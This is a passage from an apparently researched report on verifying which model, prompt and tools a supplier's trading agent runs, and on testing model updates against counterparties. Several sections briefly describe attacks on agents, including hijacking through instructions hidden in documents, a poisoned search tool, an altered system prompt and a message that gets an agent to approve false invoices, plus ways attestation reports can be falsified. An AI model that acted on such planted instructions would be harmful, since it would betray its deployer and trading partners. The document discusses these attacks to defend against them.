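The chain has never seen the supplier's prompt, so it can't calculate the expected hash. It could save the first month's hash and compare later ones with it. The supplier would have to keep anything that varies, such as the date or the customer's name, out of the hashed text, or the check would fail every day.

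Separate hashes also help with routine maintenance. If one hash covered the whole machine, a new graphics driver would look the same as a new model.

### Who the chain still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the supplier's word with trust in several other parties.

| What the chain relies on | Whom it has to trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The key in the chip | AMD, Intel or NVIDIA | Someone who extracts a key can sign false reports |
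| The verdict on the report | The attestation service, unless the chain checks the report itself | The service approves a bad report |
| The control code | Whoever has read it | The code has the right hash but adds instructions after the prompt |
| The name attached to the weights | The model's publisher | The hash is right but the name is wrong |
| The first prompt hash | The supplier | The prompt was already bad in the first month |

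More companies can be involved in setting up the machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes the model provider and the platform's owner responsible for the software image, and NVIDIA and the platform's operator responsible for the driver. Somebody has to register the image's hash before the machine can receive the keys it needs in production.

### Closed models and models behind an API

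If the weights are public, the chain can download them and compute the hash. With a closed model, only the provider can say which hash belongs to which version.

A supplier can still run a closed model on its own machines. In a design from NVIDIA, the provider delivers the weights encrypted, and attestation verifies the supplier's hardware and software. NVIDIA explains elsewhere that a machine can receive secrets such as the decryption key only after it passes attestation. If the provider also published a hash for each snapshot, the supplier could prove to the chain which version it runs without either company seeing the weights.

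More often, though, the agent sends its requests to the provider's API. The supplier's TEE could then prove which prompt the agent used and which model name it requested, but not which model answered. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that attesting the model itself would require changes to the API's serving systems, and considers such changes typically infeasible for large services. Cohere's product, however, shows that a provider can offer attestation.

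*VET Your Agent* also describes a workaround in which a TEE sits between the agent and the API and attests to the messages that pass through. The chain could then verify that OpenAI's server returned a reply labelled `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, so the supplier couldn't substitute a cheaper model from another company. But the chain would still have to trust OpenAI's label. If the label were an alias, the messages would look the same after OpenAI pointed it to a newer model. If the supplier bought access through a relay, the TEE would prove only what the relay had sent.

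### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The computer that runs the model also produces a proof that the output follows from a given input and a committed set of weights. The chain can check this proof without having the weights. A provider of closed models would also want the proof to be zero-knowledge, so that it reveals nothing else about the weights.

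These proofs are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proving takes about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, while checking takes between milliseconds and seconds. For two of the systems, the reported proving time ranges from about 24 to 1,000 times the time needed to run the model normally.

At those rates, proving a short exchange of 1,000 tokens would take between 20 seconds and 15 minutes. If the agent also read 20,000 tokens of old transcripts, proving would take between seven minutes and five hours, and perhaps longer, since some of the work grows faster than the length of the text. The chain could wait that long for a monthly quote, but two agents couldn't haggle at that speed.

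Proofs are getting faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) reports a system that needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than the earlier system zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. But *Sable* cites FlashProve, which does hide the weights and takes a similar time per active parameter on a larger model. Hiding the weights therefore needn't make proofs much slower, although the two systems ran on different hardware and proved different kinds of model.

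*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The computer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals the values along one path through the network for the customer to check. The table compares this method with zkLLM running on Llama 2 7B.

| | zkLLM | Checking one path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof or commitment | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
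| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

One path covers only a small part of the calculation, so this is closer to a spot check than a complete proof. It also reveals the weights along that path.

Proofs that took less compute wouldn't solve the API problem, because the company that runs the model would still have to produce them. The chain would also need someone to say which model a commitment belongs to.

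### Asking someone else to sign

A provider could instead sign a statement with each reply, naming the model that wrote it. This adds almost no overhead and works with closed weights. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements that link a request to its reply, even when both pass through intermediaries. These statements can expose a relay that rewrites a request, but they don't prove which weights ran or whether there was a hidden prompt. A signer could still name the wrong model, and the signature would prove only who made the claim.

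I think a provider's signature would still be better evidence than the supplier's word. The supplier profits if the chain doesn't notice a switch to a cheaper model, whereas the provider has no stake in that deal. But the provider can vouch only for what it knows. During Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, a signature naming Sonnet 4 would have been accurate even though some replies were badly degraded.

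An individual could also vouch for an agent. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes this for a platform where AI agents publish scientific papers. If an agent uses an open model, the platform checks the claimed model against public repositories and marks it "Verified". If the model is closed, a named person signs its version history and stakes some of their reputation on it, and the platform marks the agent "Attested".

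A large enough bribe could still outweigh the stake. If an attester would lose reputation worth €5,000 and had a 20% chance of being discovered, any bribe above €1,000 would be worth taking. Dogah acknowledges that a false history backed by a colluding attester remains an open problem, and the staking system is still a proposal. Even an honest attester who inspected the supplier's agent on Monday couldn't vouch for what it ran on Tuesday.

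### Checking the model, tools and prompt together

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines version checks with certificates, permissions and a signed log. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, the web-search tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values, and blocks the request if any differ.

Researchers tested ATI against 14 kinds of attack in a simulated group of universities, using five models and up to 75 trials per attack. The table shows how often ATI stopped the three attacks that changed an agent's configuration.

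| Change | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Even without the check, the poisoned tool and altered prompt often failed because the model refused to comply. Nothing stopped the model swap, because the substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job. The agent's key and certificate hadn't changed, so the agent still passed every identity check.

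The perfect scores came from an easy test, in which the program only had to detect that two values differed. All the organisations ran in a single process, and nobody tried to falsify the values. ATI checked the configuration once, when a request first arrived, and didn't check other agents that the request reached later. It identified the search tool by its module and function name. The test used no signed reports or protected hardware.

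Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that goes further, but their results don't come from it. With the package, an organisation records its agent's approved model, tools and prompt in an identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, which the recipient checks against the token. The agent's own host writes the report, so a dishonest host can falsify it.

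A bigger weakness for the chain is that the supplier decides what counts as approved. If the supplier switches to a cheaper model and issues a new token for it, the report will match the token. The chain would notice only if it had kept the old token to compare. ATI would therefore protect the chain from the supplier less well than it would protect the supplier from someone tampering with its agent.

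### A public record of the version

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing an agent's identifier and a hash of its model on a blockchain, where the supplier can't quietly rewrite them. The agent's description would include a version tag such as v2.1, and signed credentials would link the agent to a responsible person.

The record shows what the owner claimed and when, but nothing connects that claim to the model now running. Ramil and colleagues want their design to be widely usable, so they leave out trusted hardware, and they want to keep the weights secret. They therefore accept that nobody can recheck the hash while the agent is running, and they rely on the agent's behaviour to reveal a swap.

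In the worked example, a trading agent's recorded response time is normally 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the response time changes by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a rise to 280 milliseconds sets it off. A model swap that added only 30 milliseconds would go undetected, and a slow network could set off the alarm without any swap.

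Ramil and colleagues prove that the system detects any swap that moves a monitored measurement past its limit, which follows almost directly from how the alarm works. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how many real swaps would do this, and they report no experiment. The chain could set a limit on delivery quotes without a blockchain. The blockchain would add evidence for a later dispute if the supplier had recorded v2.1 there and its own files showed it was running v3.0.

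### How agents respond to proof

Evidence that a person or an ordinary program would accept may not have the same effect on a language model. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with agents selling inventions. An inventor normally hesitates to explain an idea before being paid, because the buyer could use it without paying. In an "NDAI zone", both sides' agents negotiate inside a TEE that deletes everything if they don't reach a deal, so the seller can explain the idea safely.

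Ten models played the seller's agent under four conditions. In one, the prompt said that the agent wasn't in a TEE. In the other three, it said that the agent was, and in two of those it also told the agent to call a tool that checked the attestation. The check passed in one and failed in the other. In each condition, each model had ten inventions to sell and five attempts at each, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much technical detail the seller revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

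| Model | Told it isn't in a TEE | Told it is | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

A successful attestation made seven models reveal more than they did with the claim alone, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 revealed less. On average, the successful attestation added only 0.023 to the score, whereas the claim alone had added 0.142. When the attestation failed, all ten models revealed less than they did with the claim alone.

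Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise danger but can't reliably verify safety, though their figures also allow a more favourable reading. Agents had a tool to call only in the attestation conditions, so comparing these with the bare claim mixes the effects of the proof and the tool. The prompts for the passing and failing attestations were identical, and all ten models revealed more when the attestation passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing in at least half of their runs even after a pass, so having to call the tool may have disrupted their replies.

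No agent actually ran in a TEE, and the tool's answers were scripted. The attestation also covered the seller's own environment, not the version of the agent on the other side. The result is still a reason not to hand a buying agent a report and expect it to respond sensibly. If the chain moved its agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the agent might react very differently to the same report. Ordinary software could check the report instead and hold back the order if the check failed.

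### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report can show that the supplier's agent runs a particular version, but not that the version will behave well. Even if the supplier proved that its agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the chain would still be dealing with a model that rarely cooperated in Affonso's games. A TEE also runs faulty code just as it runs good code. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can still pass every check after someone hijacks it with instructions hidden in a document, because its code and credentials haven't changed.

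The agent's memory and the data it retrieves can also alter its behaviour. The supplier could hash the memory, but the agent adds a note after every order, which changes the hash. A chain of hashes, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, could show that nobody had rewritten the old notes, but not that the new ones were accurate. It also would not reveal a mistake in the factory's stock figures, which could turn a six-day quote into an eleven-day one even with the same model and prompt.

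Finally, a report describes the agent only at the time of the check. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so the chain would need a new report whenever the machine restarted. If the chain asked for one before each order, it could learn of a new model before accepting a quote. But if it has ten months left on its contract, a report won't stop the supplier from switching models during that time.

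## How can updates be made safer for the agents on the other side?

The supplier can spare its customers some surprises by pinning its agent to a model snapshot. The supplier can then test a new model before switching and choose when to switch. The system prompt, tools and serving set-up can still change.

### How long a pin lasts

Once a provider retires a model, requests to it fail, and any agent still pinned to it stops working. The table shows how much warning three providers give.

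| Provider | Notice before retirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants; sometimes only two weeks for previews | GPT-5 Mini: announced 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 |
| Google | A published retirement date for each stable model | Gemini 2.5: in April 2026, Google moved the date to 16 October |

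These terms come from OpenAI's deprecations page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google Cloud's *Model versions* and *Vertex AI release notes*. OpenAI doesn't always give the six months' notice its own rule calls for. It announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o only three months ahead, without explaining why.

The notice also depends on where the supplier buys access to a model. Amazon's cloud service sets its own retirement dates for Claude models. DigitalOcean, which resells models from several companies, may adjust its notice periods to match the original provider's schedule. In June 2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements* warned that some models on its cloud had a retirement date but no deprecation period beforehand.

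Pinning a model version can turn many small changes into one large one. A supplier that pinned GPT-4o Mini's July 2024 snapshot has until 14 January 2027 to switch, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. If the supplier waits until then, its customers would face two and a half years of changes at once. Affonso's games didn't include Luna, so they don't show how it behaves toward other agents.

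A forced migration can change more than an agent's model. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the replacement for Opus 4.5, but its newer models reject any request that changes the temperature from the default. If the supplier had set a low temperature to keep its quotes consistent, it would have to rely on instructions instead. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its store of reusable prompts, and told customers to move the text into their own code. If a customer lost a line while copying a prompt, its agent would change even though the model stayed the same.

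The chain can't count on a pinned model version to last for a whole contract either. Anthropic lists a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each current model, usually a year after release. A one-year supply contract signed after the release would run past that date.

### When a fix can't wait

Pinning an agent preserves its faults as well as its good behavior. If an attacker finds a message that makes the supplier's agent approve false invoices, the supplier should not have to wait 60 days to change the agent. OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for safety and compliance concerns.

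The argument for keeping the old version longer is that other agents have adapted to it and that people test hurried changes less thoroughly. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong even though it had passed its tests and a small trial. The argument for correcting faults quickly is that a known fault keeps doing harm while everyone prepares for the change.

Users can also become attached to a model's faults. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, many users campaigned to keep it. A critic cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* argued that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people. The chain might also prefer the supplier's old version because it reveals the supplier's lowest price. The chain has a much weaker claim to keep getting that information than to keep getting honest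 delivery times.

A rough calculation can help the supplier decide how long to test a fix. Suppose the invoice flaw costs €400 a day, and an untested fix has a 10% chance of causing €10,000 of trouble elsewhere. Waiting 60 days would cost €24,000, while releasing the fix immediately has an expected cost of €1,000. If one day of testing lowers the chance of trouble to 4%, it costs €400 and saves an expected €600. If a second day lowers it only to 3%, it saves just €100 more for another €400. The supplier should therefore test for one day, then release the fix. It can tell its customers the same day that the agent has changed, without describing the flaw to potential attackers.

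### Better on average, worse for some

When they have time to test, most deployers check whether the new version scores higher on average. A higher average can hide negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In this invented example, the supplier tests both versions on 100 past orders from each of three customers.

| Customer | Old version correct | New version correct | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
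|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 80 | 92 | 1 | 13 |
| Hotel group | 85 | 93 | 2 | 10 |
| Restaurant chain | 95 | 87 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 260 of 300 | 272 of 300 | 13 | 25 |

Accuracy rises from 87% to 91%, but the restaurant chain gets more wrong orders than before. The chain's buying agent may also have stopped checking the kinds of order that the old version always got right.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) found this pattern in OpenAI's early GPT-3.5 models. The researchers used four prompts to ask five models, released over 18 months, whether online comments and GitHub discussions were toxic. They treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations, and 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. In one update that raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, 1.8% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

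The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. In more than half of the updates, performance on the same task improved with some prompts and declined with others. Two suppliers could therefore make the same model update, and only one might end up with a worse agent.

Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases, because single answers change too often and an overall average hides losses concentrated in one group. In the GitHub set, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the lost answers. The supplier could group its test orders by customer and by type, such as rush orders, changes to an earlier order and deliveries around public holidays.

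In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple tried to prevent negative flips through training. The old and new versions each consist of a general model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task. The method trains the new adapter a second time, pulling it towards the new version's probabilities where it predicts the next token correctly and towards the old version's where it is wrong.

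On one multiple-choice test, updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. MUSCLE cut that share to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one case that share rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count a change from one wrong answer to another as a problem, because users may have learned to work around the first. If the supplier's agent always quoted a day too few, the chain's buying agent might have learned to add one. The supplier would need the weights of both models to use MUSCLE, so it couldn't use the method on a closed model behind an API. The agent-replacement training in *TeamTR* had a similar aim to MUSCLE's.

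A deployer might instead try to predict which correct answers an update will turn wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on six updates between small open models. Updating from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 raised accuracy on school maths by 3.1 points, but the new model wrongly answered 31 of the 1,196 questions that the old one had got right. An update to Mistral raised accuracy on harder maths by 1.8 points, but the new model failed on 248 of the 449 questions that the old one had got right.

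Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in the models' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was the best sign. On harder maths and programming, comparing the probability each version assigned to the same text was often more useful. No single sign was best on every task, and combining several rarely helped.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three examples, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, even though they chose the warning signs after seeing the results. This fallback could also confuse a counterparty. If the new version sent Monday's message and the old one sent Tuesday's, "agreed in principle" might mean two things in the same negotiation. The supplier would do better to keep each customer on one version at a time.

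### Testing both sides of a conversation

These studies all score one model's answers against a correct answer, but a negotiation usually has none, and the other agent's reaction affects what happens next. OpenAI advises customers who are changing models to compare outputs, speed and cost. A supplier could make all three comparisons without noticing that its new version never cooperates again after the other agent makes a mistake.

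An interaction regression test would run the old and new versions against the same fixed partners. The supplier could set one up as follows, though this design and its thresholds are illustrative, not an established standard.

1. Build five buying agents. One copies the supplier's last move, one forgives a tenth of apparent defections, one bargains hard, one sends ambiguous orders, and one treats a quote without an expiry line as a draft. None of them changes during the test.
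2. Give both versions of the supplier's agent the same system prompt, tools, price floor and stock figures. Start half of the runs with an empty memory and half with seven months of the old version's transcripts.
3. Run 200 relationships of 12 orders for each pairing of a buying agent and a version, which makes 1,000 relationships per version.
4. After the sixth order, have the buying agent misread a firm quote as a draft and inflate its next forecast.
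5. Score each relationship as a success or failure on the four measures in the table.

The new version passes if the supplier can be 95% confident that its success rate on every measure is no more than 5 percentage points below the old version's. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time, the new version's measured rate can be at most about 2.8 points lower for it to pass. An equally good version would pass any one measure about 98% of the time, and one that is 5 points worse would pass about 5% of the time.

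| Measure | What counts as success | Old | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Every delivery estimate is honest as long as the buyer's forecasts are | 90% | 94% | Pass |
| Agreements | The agents agree on at least 11 of the 12 orders | 90% | 97% | Pass |
| Terms kept | Every order matches the agreed price, quantity and date | 90% | 90% | Pass |
| Recovery | Both agents are cooperating again within three orders of the misunderstanding | 90% | 82% | Fail |

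In these invented results, the average of the four measures rises slightly, but the new version fails because it is too unforgiving. The supplier could then adjust the model's system prompt and repeat the test.

The supplier should also look at the results for each buying agent separately, as Ma and colleagues' findings suggest. With only 200 relationships per pairing, a limit of 10 points is more realistic than 5. Even an unchanged version would, by chance, fail about one of the 20 combinations of buying agent and measure, so the supplier should rerun any failure before acting on it.

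The chain could lend the supplier a copy of its buying agent, with the price limits removed, so that the test covers habits neither company had written down. But testing against fixed partners can't show how a real buying agent would adapt over time, and a version that bargains harder could still pass all four measures. The supplier might reasonably treat higher prices as ordinary competition, but it could record the buying agents' gains as well as its own before deciding.

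### Testing a change of instructions

A deployer can change its agent's system prompt far more often than its model, but Sheng and Lu leave prompt changes to future work. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), by the team behind a health assistant called Kicker, tests such changes. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but here only the assistant's instructions change.

The procedure runs the assistant's current and proposed instructions on the same cases. If the proposed instructions fail, the procedure temporarily undoes parts of the change to find the cause, then tries up to two repairs. If no version passes, the assistant keeps its current instructions.

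The team tried two deliberately risky changes on three models. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and report its work briefly. The other also told it to clear the inbox, share requested details and stop asking questions. The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for safety reasons and eight because the assistant became less useful or more costly to run. On Qwen3-14B, adopting the changes without this check would have raised violations from 21 in 140 attacks to 39 with the first change and 55 with the second.

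The team chose both changes to cause trouble, so the high rejection rate doesn't show how the procedure would treat a good change. Repairs had mixed results. One cut violations by GPT-5.6 Luna from nine in 84 attacks to none, but a handwritten rule about what the assistant may do without permission worked just as well. The team says its procedure offers no statistical guarantee. Zero violations in 84 attacks is still compatible with a true rate of about 3.5%.

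In one test case, which resembles a trade between agents, a buyer offers 70% of the asking price and the assistant must not accept without its owner's approval. This rule protects both the owner and an honest buyer, who might otherwise rely on a deal that the owner later rejects. But most cases treat outsiders as possible attackers. To protect trading partners, the supplier would need to add cases with honest partners and check what happens to them.

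### When an earlier assurance lapses

A test result for one version of an agent is weak evidence about the next. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a profile that includes when its own assurance stops being valid. The paper is a working draft, and the scheme isn't in use yet. Each profile would cover a particular deployment, including the model version, control code, tools and access rights. It would record how independently the agent acts, where it may operate, what it may do and which controls contain it.

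Each profile would have an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that void it earlier. The list would normally include:

- a new area of work
- permission to take more consequential actions
- the removal of a critical control
- new ways for agents to delegate to one another
- a change to the model or control code that can alter tested behaviour

The last item is hard to apply, because the supplier may not know whether a new model alters tested behaviour until it has repeated the tests. Suspending the profile after every model change and restoring it once the new version passes would be safer. Hsu and colleagues also mention letting profiles expire after a set number of days unless renewed, which would limit the damage from unreported changes.

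Some changes would require only a partial retest, which could make frequent updates affordable. In the earlier example, a €1,000 certificate earned the supplier only €750 before the model changed again. If a partial retest cost €300, the supplier would lose €250 on the first version but gain €450 on each later one.

Hsu and colleagues list counterparties among the people who would rely on these profiles. Each profile would state whether it came from the deployer's documents, the deployer's tests or an independent assessor's tests. But even an independently tested agent can pad every delivery estimate without exceeding its permissions.

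### What a contract can add

The chain could also ask for protection in its supply contract. The table separates terms already in use from those only proposed or suggested.

| Term | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the provider | Anthropic gives its customers 60 days before retiring a model | In use between providers and deployers |
| Minimum availability after deprecation | Google Cloud's terms of service set one for products such as Gemini Code Assist | In use between a provider and its customers |
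| Assurance that lapses after a material change | A voided reliability profile | Proposed by Hsu and colleagues |
| Notice to the counterparty | The supplier gives the chain 30 days' warning of a new model | Suggested here |
| Trial period | The chain can cancel any order within two days during the first month | Suggested here |
| Smaller stakes | The new version has less freedom on its first three orders | Suggested here |
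| Right to renegotiate | The chain can reopen the price if deliveries become slower | Suggested here |

If the provider gives the supplier 60 days' notice, the supplier could test for the first 30 days and still give the chain 30 days' notice. For urgent fixes, the contract could allow same-day notice and a test afterwards. A supplier with many customers could also start the trial period with a few of them, as in a staged rollout.

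Reducing the stakes with smaller orders makes more sense when a bad deal would leave the chain worse off than no deal, as in the failed top-up order. In the one-year contract described earlier, the chain gains €30 a pallet with six-day delivery and still gains €15 with eleven-day delivery. If it normally buys 40 pallets a month and cuts its first order after an update to ten, it gives up between €450 and €900, unless another supplier can fill the gap. It would do better to order the usual amount and narrow the delivery window from 14 days to seven until the new version has proved reliable.

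A right to renegotiate works best if it depends on behaviour. For example, the price could drop from €130 to €115 a pallet once delivery times average more than eight days over three orders. The lower price would fully compensate the chain for eleven-day delivery. If an update lengthened delivery from six days to eleven with ten months left on the contract, the chain would lose €1,800 instead of €6,000. The supplier would gain €600 over the first three months but lose €2,800 over the next seven, so it would have good reason to test the new version first or return to six days.

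The chain wouldn't have to detect or prove an update to use this clause. But the supplier would also have to pay when the factory was simply busy, and might ask for a higher price in return. The clause would protect only the delivery time, so the two companies would need a separate clause for any other behavior they wanted to preserve.
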